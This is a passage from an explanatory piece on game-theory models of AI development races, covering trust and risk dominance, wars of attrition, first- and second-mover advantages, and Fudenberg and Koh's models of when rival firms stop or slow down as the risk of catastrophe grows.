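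C ≥ A(1 − e^(−B))(1 − h)/(1 − s) − 1

If the rival races, the state should still pause when

C ≥ sA(e^B − 1)(1 − h)/(1 − s) − 1

For two equal states with A = 1 and σ = 0.1, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. Both should race if C is below 1.59, meaning that losing control is less than 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.59 and 8.86, joint pausing and joint racing are both equilibria. Above 8.86, each should pause whatever the other does. If σ doubles to 0.2, the thresholds fall to 0.76 and 2.16, because cutting corners on safety gives a less reliable lead.

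Inequality creates a different problem, in which the danger comes from the side that is behind. Suppose one state has a 95 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice, with A and σ as before. The stronger state should pause whatever its rival does, because racing would add little to its chances. The weaker state should race against it unless C is at least 3.9, because racing raises its chance of winning from 5 to 19 per cent. The paper calls this situation "subversion".

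These numbers depend heavily on the assumed 15 per cent chance of disaster in a race, which the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. At 5 per cent, the two thresholds for equal states would be about 2.9 and 5.2. Also, when both states pause in the model, one of them still wins, only more slowly and safely, so the thresholds don't directly apply to an agreement not to build superintelligence at all. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

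*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) makes the stronger claim that mutual restraint on frontier AI is "the rational choice for each state". In the model for equal states, restraint is rational regardless of what the rival does only if C is above 8.86. Between 1.59 and 8.86, it is rational only for a state that trusts its rival enough. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* calls a state "partly self-deterred" if it would share in the catastrophe it risks. In that model, fear of catastrophe discourages some cheating, but a state tempted to cheat purely to reach AGI first is deterred only if it also expects to be caught.

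### Why two willing sides may still race

Suppose joint restraint pays each side 10, racing alone pays 8, joint racing pays 4 and restraint alone pays 0.

| Own choice | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 4 |

Joint restraint is an equilibrium and the best outcome for both sides, giving each 10. But a side that holds back risks getting 0, while one that races is sure of at least 4. If q is the chance that the rival will restrain itself, restraint yields 10q on average and racing yields 8q + 4(1 − q). Restraint is better only if q is more than two thirds.

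A side that had no idea what its rival would do, and so put q at one half, would expect 5 from restraint and 6 from racing, so it would race. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called an equilibrium in a symmetric game like this one risk-dominant when its strategy is the better choice against a rival equally likely to race or hold back. Joint racing is risk-dominant here, although joint restraint gives each side more than twice the payoff. This is because a side loses 2 by racing when its rival holds back, but loses 4 by holding back when its rival races.

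Each side's trust also depends on what it thinks the other believes. Suppose A is willing to hold back but sees a 40 per cent chance that B's intelligence service has wrongly concluded that A will race. B would then race in self-defence, so A can put the chance of B's restraint at no more than 60 per cent. That is less than the two thirds A needs to hold back, so A races too. This can happen even if neither side is aggressive. *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* describes a similar failure at an earlier stage, when each state decides how far to open its AI industry to oversight. Even if both states would prefer restraint, it can fail because one doubts that the other will make its actions verifiable.

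Restraint requires less trust when the shared danger is greater. For equal states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, with A = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state needs to be 79 per cent sure that its rival will pause if C is 2, but only 48 per cent sure if C is 3 and 20 per cent sure if C is 5. Joint pausing first becomes an equilibrium at a C of 1.59 and becomes risk-dominant at about 2.9. In Tan's example at V = 50, mutual waiting is risk-dominant once D is above 45. With D = 100, a state needs to be only 18 per cent sure that its rival will never deploy. Even that is difficult in Tan's race, because "never" has to include the years when deployment has become safer and more profitable.

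The required trust depends on the payoffs when only one side races, as well as on the danger. In the table above, cutting the payoff from racing alone from 8 to 5 lowers the required trust from two thirds to four ninths. Leaving that payoff at 8 and instead raising the payoff from holding back alone from 0 to 3 lowers it to one third. A state that could survive being cheated, because it could catch up quickly or had a guaranteed share of the benefits, could therefore hold back on much weaker assurances.

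## How a war of attrition works, and when both sides hold back

When each side would gain more by moving second than by moving first, neither has to fear that the other will go first. Two rivals can then hold back for years without trusting each other. But each is waiting only because the other might go first, so this kind of restraint is usually temporary.

### How fast each side gives way

*The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) analyses contests that animals settle by display instead of fighting. The animal that stays longer wins, and both incur losses until one leaves. Suppose that winning is worth 10 and that each side loses 1 for every month the contest lasts.

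If both sides planned to stay for the same fixed time, each could do better by changing its plan. If both planned to stay for four months, each would have an even chance of winning and would expect to gain 5 − 4 = 1. Either could get about 6 by staying a day longer. If both planned to stay for more than five months, each would expect a loss and would do better to leave at once.

The solution is for each side to leave at a random time. If the rival gives way with hazard rate h, staying a little longer costs 1 a month and brings an expected gain of 10h a month. The two are equal when h is 0.1. More generally, if c is the cost of delay and v is the prize for outlasting the rival,

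h = c/v

Each side would stay for ten months on average if the other never left. But the contest ends when either side leaves, so it lasts five months on average. Half of all contests end within three and a half months, and about 9 per cent last more than a year. Each side wins half the time, which is worth 5 on average, and loses 5 on average to the delay, so its expected net gain is zero. However long the contest has already lasted, it will continue for another five months on average, and neither side has any more reason to leave than it had on the first day.

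Maynard Smith showed that this behaviour is evolutionarily stable, meaning that in a population that follows it, a rare individual with a different strategy would not do better. The lecture notes *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011) prove that it is the only such strategy for this contest. No animal has to choose its staying time at random, because each could have its own fixed time, as long as those times vary across the population in the right way. According to Nalebuff and Riley (1985), later work gave each contestant a definite plan by assuming that it has private information, such as how hungry it is. The outcome still looks random to a rival that can't see this information.

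A contestant also has reason to hide its plans. If it showed that it would soon leave, its rival would outstay it. If bluffing carried no penalty, everyone would claim to be staying forever. Maynard Smith therefore predicted that contests would vary greatly in length and that animals would display with the same intensity however long they were going to stay. He found support for both predictions in Simpson's 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish, in which the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until close to the end. This evidence is modest, since other models could also produce contests of very different lengths, and Maynard Smith admitted that his model did not explain the variety of behaviour within contests. If he is right, though, it is hard to tell from a rival's outward patience how much longer it will wait.

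### When one side gives way at once

The same contest also has equilibria without delay. If A expects B to stay for more than ten months, A cannot gain by competing, so it leaves immediately. B then loses nothing by planning to stay and gets the full 10.

*The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) finds all the equilibria for two players, including those between these extremes. For example, A might give way at the start with a probability of 30 per cent, and if it doesn't, both sides then give way at a rate of 0.1 a month. B's expected payoff is then 3 and A's is zero. Only one side can have a chance of giving way at the start, because the other would then gain by waiting an instant.

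Two equal rivals therefore need a way to decide who gives up. Maynard Smith showed that a visible difference can decide this even if it has no effect on who would win a long contest. If the animal that arrived second always leaves, each expects to gain 5 instead of zero, because each is equally likely to have arrived first. The opposite rule, that the first to arrive always leaves, is just as stable. Nalebuff and Riley found that such irrelevant differences can also support very lopsided behaviour when contestants have private information.

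In the random equilibrium, the side that values the prize more can, strangely, be more likely to give way first. Suppose that winning is worth 20 to A but only 10 to B. B has to give way at a rate of 0.05 a month to keep A indifferent, while A has to give way at 0.1 a month to keep B indifferent, so A gives way first two times out of three. As Hendricks and his co-authors note, Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson have argued that players are more likely to settle on an equilibrium in which one of them gives way immediately. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2019), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, also cast doubt on random waiting between unequal players when payoffs fluctuate during the contest.

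### How long rivals wait to move

For rivals who are holding back from a move, giving way means moving first. The prize for outlasting the other side is F − L, the difference between going second and going first. Waiting postpones L, which costs rL a year at a discount rate of r, but it also brings in rW a year from continued restraint. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side therefore moves at the rate

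h = r(L − W)/(F − L)

With the earlier payoffs of L = 4, F = 10 and W = 1, and a discount rate of 10 per cent, h is 0.3/6, or 5 per cent a year. Since either side can end the restraint, the combined rate is 10 per cent a year, and the restraint lasts ten years on average. Small changes in the payoffs can make it much longer or shorter.

| L | F | W | Rate at which each side moves | Average time until the first move |
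|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 5% a year | 10 years |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 2.5% a year | 20 years |
| 7 | 10 | 1 | 20% a year | 2.5 years |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 1.7% a year | 30 years |
| 4 | 10 | 3.9 | 0.17% a year | 300 years |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | Never | No move |

Making second place better lengthens the wait, but restraint is still permanent only if W is at least L. The shift from temporary to permanent restraint is less abrupt than this condition suggests, because the average wait is already 300 years when W is just below L. An average wait of ten years, however, still leaves a chance of nearly 10 per cent that someone will move in the first year.

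The players themselves gain nothing from this delay. Each expects 4, exactly what it would get by moving immediately. In a preemption game each expects F when L is higher, and here each expects L when F is higher, so in both cases the contest uses up the difference. People outside the contest may still benefit greatly if the move would put them at risk. They would lose that benefit if the players agreed on who should go first, although the agreement would raise the players' combined payoff from 8 to 14. (The same formula applies to rivals who are waiting for each other to stop.)

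Permanent restraint also requires W to be at least L for both sides. In this kind of game, if only one side meets that condition, its firm commitment to restraint can lead the other to move. Suppose that each side gets 4 from moving first, but A gets 6 from waiting forever and B gets only 1. A will never move. B knows this, so it has no reason to wait and moves at once.

If L changes over time, W has to be compared with L's highest value. In the adoption race, L peaked some time after the start. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson instead assume that L falls from the start, so W has to be at least as large as L on the first day. If W is smaller, both sides can still end up holding back forever by chance. Suppose that moving first (L) is worth 10 today and 1 less each year, moving second is always worth 5 more than moving first, and waiting forever (W) is worth 4. Each side moves at a rate of 20 per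 cent a year for six years. From then on, moving first is worth no more than waiting forever, so neither side has any reason to move. The chance that neither moves during those six years is about 9 per cent.

This outcome depends on the temptation ending on the same date for both. If it ended after five years for A and six for B, B would know in year 5 that A was never going to move, so B would move then. Expecting this, A would not move shortly before year 5, so B would have no reason to wait until then. The same reasoning applies to every earlier date, so B moves immediately. Hendricks and his co-authors conclude that such random waiting is unlikely in a contest with a time limit unless the two sides are alike. With fixed payoffs and no time limit, the problem doesn't arise because L never falls below W.

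A threat can also end restraint. Suppose A would get 12 from waiting forever, 10 from moving first today, and only 5 from coming second in three years. If B threatens to move in three years, A does better to move now. A's early move and B's threat form a Nash equilibrium, but B would have no reason to carry out the threat if it too would get more from waiting forever than from moving in year 3. In that case the equilibrium is not subgame perfect, while the one in which both wait forever is.

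### What makes second place better

The first firm to try a new technology often shows everyone else whether it works. Suppose adopting it costs 10 and, if it works, the first firm earns 30 and the second earns 22. The second firm sees the result at once and adopts only if the technology works. If the chance of success is p, adopting first is worth 30p − 10 on average, and adopting second is worth 12p. If neither firm ever adopts, both get zero.

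| Chance of success | L | F | What happens at a discount rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 9.6 | Each hurries to be first |
| 50% | 5 | 6 | First move after 1 year on average |
| 40% | 2 | 4.8 | First move after 7 years on average |
| 35% | 0.5 | 4.2 | First move after 37 years on average |
| 30% | −1 | 3.6 | Neither ever moves |

Hoppe's 2000 model, summarized in her later survey, adds this kind of learning to Fudenberg and Tirole's adoption race. When success is likely, the firms preempt each other as before. Below a critical probability of success, one firm adopts at the date that is best for the leader, and the other does better by waiting to see what happens. A small fall in the chance of success to below this level can therefore raise both firms' payoffs, because it ends the costly rush to be first.

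Hoppe also describes a 1992 model by Mariotti, in which the first adoption reveals a technology's quality to everyone and there is some chance that nobody ever adopts it. In Kapur's 1995 version, the first adoption gives only a hint of the quality. The remaining firms revise their beliefs and start another waiting contest, so waiting to learn from others can delay each later adoption as well as the first.

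A firm gains from learning only if it can escape the consequences of its rival's failure. Suppose the chance of success is 50 per cent and a failure would reduce each firm's payoff by 6, whoever caused it. The expected payoff from moving first, L, falls from 5 to 2, and the payoff from moving second, F, falls from 6 to 3. The gap between them stays the same, as in Tan's model of shared catastrophe. But moving first is now worth less compared with never moving, so the average wait rises from one year to two and a half. If a failure would reduce each firm's payoff by 10 or more, waiting forever becomes an equilibrium. A shared loss therefore strengthens restraint when both sides would rather be second, even though it cancels out in a race to be first.

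Cheap imitation can have a similar effect to learning, because the pioneer may pay for research, testing and safety measures that its rival can copy for much less. In *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages*, Dai, Jiang and Wang (2023) studied two firms entering a market in which the second to enter has lower costs. They found that, depending on conditions, both firms wait for higher demand, compete to enter, wait to be the follower, or enter at random. The follower enters immediately after the leader only when demand is very high.

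A firm can benefit from moving second even when doing so brings no direct saving. Reinganum (1985), in *A Two-Stage Model of Research and Development with Endogenous Second-Mover Advantages*, modeled a contest where the winner of the research stage may also move first in development. The firm that leads development invests less than each of the others, is the least likely to win the patent, and has the lowest expected payoff. Development therefore starts some time after the research is complete. The research leader still expects more revenue than its rivals over the two stages together, so a firm can want to win the research stage even though it would rather not lead development.

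Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube found that firms race to enter a market first if quality improves for free over time, but the race becomes a waiting game if improvement requires enough spending on research. In another of Hoppe's models, firms can learn about a technology from their own research and from a rival's adoption. When adopting second is attractive enough, a firm with a rival may require a higher expected profit before adopting than a monopolist would.

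Evidence from real markets suggests that following is often better than going first. Hoppe cites research by Golder and Tellis on 50 markets, in which late entrants were more successful on average and almost half of the pioneers did not survive. Earlier studies tended to find an advantage for pioneers, but they left out those that failed. However, a study by Lilien and Yoon of 112 new industrial products in France found that followers did better the sooner they entered. These results concern payoffs and do not show that firms deliberately waited for others to go first, since a firm may enter late because its product was not ready.

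### When first and second place both have advantages

Many contests give players reasons both to wait and to move early. According to Stańczak and Struski, Park and Smith covered a wide range of these contests in 2008 by letting each player's reward depend on its place in the order of moves. The title of their paper, *Caller number five and related timing games*, suggests a radio contest in which only the fifth caller wins, so players want others to call first but risk waiting too long. The war of attrition and the preemption game are special cases in which the rewards favour the last and the first player to move, respectively.

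In other models, the advantage shifts unpredictably between moving first and moving second. Steg showed that symmetric games of this kind can still have equilibria with equal payoffs for both players. When moving second is better, neither player moves as long as the value of moving first is expected to rise. They start moving at random times only once they expect to lose by waiting.

In Steg and Thijssen's coffee shop example, a war of attrition can turn into a race to preempt. While second place is better and delay is costly, each shop switches franchise at a rate equal to its expected loss from waiting divided by F − L, the advantage of going second. As the new franchise becomes more promising, this advantage shrinks towards zero and the rate rises without limit. If profits changed predictably, one shop would be certain to switch before the race began, but with random profits the race can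 begin before either has switched. Because each shop knows this, it is willing to switch at a lower profit than it would require without a rival, even while second place is still better.

Both forces also appear in Stańczak and Struski's working paper of September 2026, in which retailers earn a margin while they wait to raise their prices. A retailer can earn even more after its rival has raised its price, but the last to move also incurs a penalty, even if it follows only a moment later. The same conflict arises when two factories put off maintenance. Each gains customers if the other shuts down first, but the extra work may then cause its own machines to fail.

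Suppose each side earns 1 a month while both wait and 2 a month once its rival has moved, the last to move loses 10, and both must move within a year. If both move at once, one side, chosen at random, counts as the last. If they agreed to move together in month 12, either could gain by moving slightly earlier to avoid any risk of the penalty. The same is true of any other date, so no non-binding agreement on a common date can hold. In the symmetric equilibrium, neither side moves for about five months, and each then moves at a random time before the end of the year. The first move comes after 7.8 months on average. If the penalty were 15, the average would fall to 5.7 months, because each side would be more afraid of being last.

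These results assume that each player chooses its date at the start and keeps to it even after seeing its rival move. Stańczak and Struski defend this with examples such as promotions and maintenance work that firms book well in advance, but they acknowledge that the equilibrium may fail if changing the date is free. In the example above, if a player could change its plan after its rival moved, it would stay until month 12, since it would already owe the penalty and would be earning 2 a month. Moving second would then be better than moving first before month 7 and worse afterwards, so both sides would hold back for the full seven months, and then one would move. Rivals that watch and respond to each other are closer to this case, in which restraint ends on a date both can foresee.

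## When both sides stop if each sees the other at once

When rivals are already racing, watching each other closely can make them stop at a predictable level of technology. Fudenberg and Koh prove this in the August 2026 version of *Racing to Ruin*, for a baseline model in which each firm sees at once whether the other has stopped.

In the model, two identical firms improve their technology at the same steady speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. It keeps the profits from what it has built, although these shrink if its rival goes on improving. The more advanced technology, the frontier, sets the hazard rate of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The disaster might be an AI system that improves itself beyond anyone's control or lets somebody build a deadly pathogen. A firm just behind the frontier adds nothing to the danger. The hazard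 continues while either firm is developing and falls to zero once both have stopped.

### The frozen-rival ceiling

Suppose that a firm's rival has stopped for good at the same level of technology. The firm earns π a year and discounts the future at rate r. If it stops too, it will earn π forever in complete safety, which is worth π/r. If it develops for a short extra time dt, its profit rises at a proportional rate m, but a disaster occurs with probability λdt. Its expected payoff is then approximately

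π dt + (1 − r dt)(1 − λ dt)(1 + m dt)π/r ≈ π/r + (m − λ)(π/r)dt

The firm should therefore continue if m, the proportional gain from further progress, is larger than λ, the hazard rate. Suppose it earns 100 a year and the discount rate is 10 per cent, so that stopping is worth 1,000. If progress raises profits by 8 per cent a year and the hazard rate is 5 per cent, continuing adds 80 a year in value against an expected loss of 50. At a hazard rate of 12 per cent, the expected loss would be 120 a year, so the firm should stop. The discount rate does not affect this choice, because the firm's earnings in the extra time exactly offset the delay to its later income.

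The frozen-rival ceiling, τR, is the first level at which m is no larger than λ when both firms are there. In their July draft, Fudenberg and Koh described it as the stopping point of a firm that keeps believing, wrongly, that its rival is about to stop. This belief gives the firm the most reason to continue, since a rival that went on improving would erode the firm's profits. If further progress isn't worth the risk under this belief, it isn't worth the risk under any other.

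To prove that neither firm goes beyond the ceiling, first suppose that firm A has stopped and firm B has reached the ceiling. The hazard is at least as large as B's gain from further progress, so B stops immediately. The same holds if A stopped at a lower level, because the model assumes that a firm's proportional gain from further progress is no larger when its rival is further behind.

Suppose both firms are still active at the ceiling. If A stops, B will see it and stop too, for the reason just given, so A can keep its current profit forever with no further danger. If A continues, the best it can hope for is that B's technology stays where it is, and even that would not justify the risk. So A stops, and B can reason the same way. Neither firm has to trust the other's goodwill, because each knows its rival would stop too out of self-interest.

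The argument holds only if each firm sees a halt immediately, is sure that the other is rational, and cannot restart. If news of a halt arrives late, or a firm suspects that its rival would never stop, the race can go past the ceiling.

### The floor, and who stops first

Fudenberg and Koh also find that in every equilibrium, unless disaster strikes first, the frontier reaches at least the level at which a monopolist would stop. A monopolist here is a firm whose rival's technology never got beyond its starting point. The last firm to stop always has a rival at or behind its own level, so it has at least as much to gain from progress as the monopolist. The firms also can't agree to stop together below the monopolist's stopping level, because as soon as one stopped, the other would do better to continue alone.

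Between the floor and the ceiling, the firms must either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different levels, both below it. They can't stop together any earlier, because each would rather be the survivor. One firm also can't stop early while the other continues to the ceiling, because the early stopper would have done better to wait.

Which pattern occurs depends on a firm's payoff from stopping first, given its rival's response. If this payoff is higher at the ceiling than at every earlier level, both firms stop at the ceiling in every equilibrium. A firm would stop earlier only if it feared that its rival would otherwise stop first at some later point that was worse for both. But the rival would stop there only if it had a similar fear about a still later point, and so on up to the ceiling, where there is no later point to fear.

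### A contest for shares of a prize

One of the paper's examples is a contest in which technology determines how two firms share a market. With a share sensitivity of 1, two equal firms get half each, a firm that is one year ahead gets 73 per cent, and a firm that is two years ahead gets 88 per cent. The prize also grows by 0.3 a year with a firm's own technology. At a tie, a firm's proportional gain from progress is therefore 0.3 from the larger prize plus 0.5 from the larger share, or 0.8 in total. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 0.4:

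λ(t) = 0.2e^(0.4t)

It reaches 0.8 when t = ln(4)/0.4, so the ceiling is about 3.47 years of development. A monopolist has less to gain because it already has most of the market. Its gain is 0.3 + 1/(e^t + 1), which falls to the level of the hazard after about 1.91 years. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real technology. The table varies them one at a time, and the chances of disaster follow from adding up the hazard over time.

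| | Floor | Ceiling | Chance of disaster before the floor | Chance of disaster before the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.91 | 3.47 | 44% | 78% |
| Firms always split the market equally | 1.01 | 1.01 | 22% | 22% |
| Share sensitivity of 2 | 1.60 | 4.68 | 36% | 94% |
| Initial hazard of 0.4 | 0.94 | 1.73 | 36% | 63% |
| Hazard grows at a rate of 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.73 | 34% | 53% |

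Stronger rivalry raises the ceiling because a small lead then wins more of the market. The floor first rises from 1.01 to 1.91, because even a firm with a weak rival has a reason to improve once market shares depend on technology. It then falls to 1.60 when shares depend on technology so strongly that a small lead wins nearly the whole market.

Greater danger lowers both limits. It also lowers the total chance of disaster in these examples, because the firms stop much sooner. With an initial hazard of 0.8 or more, they would not develop the technology at all. Unlike the cost of disaster in Tan's model, the hazard doesn't cancel out here, because a firm that stops at the ceiling ends the danger.

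With a discount rate of 10 per cent, the payoff from stopping first in the original example keeps rising until the ceiling, so both firms stop there in every equilibrium. With a share sensitivity of 2, they can stop at different times. If one firm is expected to stop first, it stops at about 3.9 years and the other at about 4.2, well before the ceiling of 4.68. The first firm keeps only about 38 per cent of the market, but stopping first leads its rival to stop sooner, because a firm that is already ahead gains less from extending its lead. A heavy penalty for falling behind therefore makes stopping first more costly, but it can also make the other firm quicker to follow.

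Market size matters only if it changes the proportional gain from progress. In the contest, a prize ten times as large would leave the floor and the ceiling unchanged. Fudenberg and Koh also describe firms that compete on quantity and use technology to cut their costs. For those firms, a larger market lowers both limits.

### A race with a limit can still be deadly

The ceiling limits how far the technology goes, but in the original example the firms have only a 22 per cent chance of reaching it without a disaster. Even the monopolist faces a 44 per cent chance of disaster before it chooses to stop.

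The firms themselves would be better off with much less development. If they could sign a binding contract, they would ignore gains made at each other's expense and count only the growth of the prize, which is 0.3 a year. They would stop after 1.01 years, when the hazard reaches that level. With an initial prize of 1 a year and a discount rate of 10 per cent, stopping then would be worth about 5.3 to each firm. Racing to the ceiling is worth only 3.6, less than the 5.0 each would get by never starting.

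Seeing each other's moves immediately does not solve this problem because the firms begin in a prisoner's dilemma. If one firm stops at the outset and the other continues to its own best stopping point, the first gets about 1.0 and the second about 8.5. Each would continue if the other stopped, because it would get only 5.0 by stopping too. Each would also continue if the other raced to the ceiling, because it would get 3.6 by continuing and 1.0 by stopping. Seeing a halt immediately helps only once the danger is high enough that the rival would want to stop too.

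The firms in the model also ignore everyone else's losses. In a disaster they lose only their future profits, so a society that would lose much more should want them to stop well before the point that is best for the firms.

The ceiling also depends on the assumption that the danger ends when development stops. An appendix to the paper considers a hazard that stays at its highest level after everyone has stopped. By stopping, a firm can then prevent the danger from growing but cannot remove it. The relevant comparison is now between the gain from progress, m, and λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard rises. In the original example this expression never reaches 0.4, while m is 0.8 at a tie, so the result no longer sets any limit to the race. This is a serious qualification for AI, because a dangerous system can remain dangerous after its developer stops work on the next one.

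### Pausing while safety research catches up

Restraint can also mean slowing down rather than stopping permanently. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower AI development to give safety research and institutions time to catch up, and the heads of other American AI companies supported him. In another working paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

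Each firm now chooses its speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant speed g, between zero and one, whatever the firms do. It determines a safety threshold, the highest level of capability that carries no risk. When the frontier is above this threshold, there is a hazard that may grow with the distance between the two. A pause lets the threshold catch up, but some hazard remains until it does.

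A firm's profit grows at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at rate β when its rival's does. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow if they advance together. Each firm always sees the other's capability.

The paper concentrates on Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's plan is always the best response to the other's and depends only on the present situation, whatever happened before. It compares two plans:

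- **Racing.** Each firm always develops at full speed.
- **Pacing.** Two tied firms advance together at the speed of safety research. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. A firm that falls behind develops at full speed, and the leader decides when to wait for it.

Suppose first that the hazard is a constant λ everywhere above the threshold. Pacing is an equilibrium if

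λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

and racing is an equilibrium if

λ ≤ (1 − g)α

Both conditions compare the hazard with the profit growth that a firm gives up by slowing from full speed to g. The difference is in what the rival does. A firm that breaks away from pacing for good can count on the growth it would have if its rival raced as well, which is (1 − g)(α − β) more than under pacing. If this is larger than the hazard, pacing fails. When the rival races regardless, a leader that slows down loses (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress hurts it either way. (For a firm that is tied with such a rival, slowing down would not even reduce the danger, because the rival would carry the frontier forward alone.)

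Let α be 20 per cent a year, β 12 per cent, the discount rate 10 per cent and the hazard 6 per cent.

| Speed of safety research, g | Pacing requires a hazard of at least | Racing requires a hazard of at most | Which plans are equilibria at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.2% | 18% | Racing |
| 0.5 | 4% | 10% | Both |
| 0.8 | 1.6% | 4% | Pacing |

At g = 0.5, a firm is worth 16.7 times its current yearly profit if both firms pace and 12.5 times if both race. Both would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. If each expects the other to match its speed, racing adds 4 per cent a year to profit growth but brings a 6 per cent hazard, so both hold back. If a leader expects its rival to race regardless, slowing down would avoid the same hazard but lower its profit growth by 10 per cent a year, so it races. The firms face a trust dilemma like those in the one-shot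 models, even though here they can see each other perfectly.

In an example from the paper, a firm with a small lead can slow to the speed of safety research and let its rival catch up. This is the leader's best choice if both firms will keep to that speed from then on. If the rival will keep racing, the leader does slightly better by racing from the start, which is worth 0.345 per unit of its initial profit, than by slowing down and then resuming the race, which is worth 0.340.

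Pacing also has to begin early enough. In the example with g = 0.5, two tied firms would pause only if the frontier was no more than about 1.6 years of full-speed development above the safety threshold. At that limit, the pause would last 3.2 years, with a 17 per cent chance of disaster before it ended. If the frontier was any further above the threshold, the firms would lose more by waiting than they gained, and both would race even under the pacing plan.

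When danger is above the upper threshold, racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium for the two firms, but other equilibria may still be unsafe. For equilibria in which firms can also respond to past behaviour, Fudenberg and Koh derive an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date. The limit applies if safety research advances at more than half of full speed, the discount rate exceeds α, and the firms start together at the threshold.

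### Why faster safety research may not end the race

With a constant hazard, racing stops being an equilibrium once safety research is fast enough. Both thresholds fall towards zero as g approaches one, because the firms then give up hardly any growth by pacing. In the example, this happens once g is above 0.7.

This result depends on a sudden jump in danger. The firms face the full 6 per cent hazard however slightly the frontier exceeds the safety threshold. If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises with the distance above the threshold, faster safety research has opposite effects. It reduces the growth that firms gain by racing, but it also keeps the frontier closer to the threshold, so racing becomes dangerous more slowly.

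To handle a changing hazard, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ in the two conditions with an effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race from the safety threshold worth as much as the race with the changing hazard. As g approaches one, the effective hazard and the growth gained by racing shrink in proportion to each other.

Suppose the hazard rises by 0.3 percentage points for each year of full-speed development above the threshold, with the other numbers unchanged. Racing is then an equilibrium at every g below one. Pacing is also an equilibrium at g = 0.9 and 0.99, but not at 0.5. Faster safety research still cuts the chance of disaster within 50 years of racing, from 85 per cent at g = 0.5 to 31 per cent at 0.9 and 4 per cent at 0.99. Safety research can therefore be very valuable even if it does not make the firms slow down.

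Pacing never becomes harder to sustain when safety progress is faster, the hazard is higher or the discount rate is lower. The discount rate matters when the hazard rises with distance, because the worst dangers of a race then come late. With a constant hazard, it affects neither threshold, just as it did not affect the ceiling in the earlier model.

### What the option to resume changes

In *Racing to Ruin*, a halt is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh justify this by saying that rebuilding a firm's teams, infrastructure and organization might be too costly. They leave restarting to future work. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* instead assumes that a firm can return to full speed instantly and at no cost.

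The option to resume racing lets firms punish each other. Two firms could agree to pace together and to race forever if either ever stops pacing, a plan known as a grim trigger. Fudenberg and Koh show that, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this plan can sustain pacing exactly when both firms prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing. As in the adoption race, restraint has to be the better choice at the start and at every later point.

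A firm that has stopped for good can't make such a threat. With α at 20 per cent and β at 12, two firms whose halts were permanent would keep racing until the hazard reached 20 per cent a year, because each would compare the danger with its whole gain from moving ahead of a rival that had stopped. If firms can resume, pacing can hold at a hazard of 4 per cent when g is 0.5. The difference arises partly because pacing still allows half the growth, and partly because a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same. The comparison is only approximate, since the hazard behaves differently in the two models.

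The drawback of letting firms resume is that restraint then depends on what they expect of each other. Pacing and racing can both be equilibria at the same level of danger, whereas no equilibrium goes past the ceiling when halts are permanent and visible. Under a grim trigger, a single departure also leads to a permanent race between both firms. The ordinary pacing plan lets them recover if the firm that breaks away does not get too far ahead, because its rival catches up and both return to the speed of safety research.

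When firms can reward and punish each other, the best arrangement for them can be more dangerous for everyone else than pacing, even if they could have sustained pacing. Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing the technology, risking disaster as they do. It gives both firms a higher payoff than pacing when the hazard is constant and in the range where both plans are equilibria, and r + λ is below α. The example with g = 0.5 meets these conditions, since r + λ is 16 per cent and α is 20 per cent.

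Real halts probably fall between the two assumptions. A laboratory that paused for a month could return to nearly full speed, but one that had dismissed its researchers and given up its computing capacity could not. A long pause may therefore gradually weaken the threat of resuming that helps sustain it, especially if one side would take longer to restart than the other.

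## What slow detection and distrust do to restraint

Two firms can stop at the frozen-rival ceiling because each knows that the other will see it stop and follow at once. In the August version of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh drop this assumption, so a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random lag. If the lag is long enough, two firms that would both like to stop can keep racing until disaster strikes. The paper then adds a chance that the rival would never stop, whatever it saw. This undermines restraint more than the lag does, because below a certain level of trust neither firm ever stops in any equilibrium.

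### Between stopping and being noticed

News that a rival has stopped arrives at a constant hazard rate ω, the detection rate, so the average lag is 1/ω. The news is always true, but it doesn't include when the rival stopped.

During the lag, the firm that stopped suffers in two ways. Its technology stands still while its rival's improves, so its profits shrink. The danger also continues, because the rival is still pushing the frontier forward. When the news arrives, the rival stops too if both firms are already past the ceiling, and the danger ends. (This needs one extra assumption, that once progress is not worth the risk for two level firms, it never becomes worth it again.)

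In the paper's main example, a firm's profits grow at a rate of α = 0.5 as its own technology improves and shrink at a rate of β = 0.25 as its rival's improves. The discount rate is r = 0.1. The hazard is constant at λ = 1 while any firm is racing, so a race lasts one time unit on average before disaster. Because the hazard is larger than α, the ceiling is at the starting point, and each firm would want to stop immediately if it knew the other would.

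Three payoffs matter, all measured per unit of a firm's current profit. If both firms race forever, profits grow at α − β, while discounting and the hazard together reduce the value of the future at r + λ. Racing forever is therefore worth

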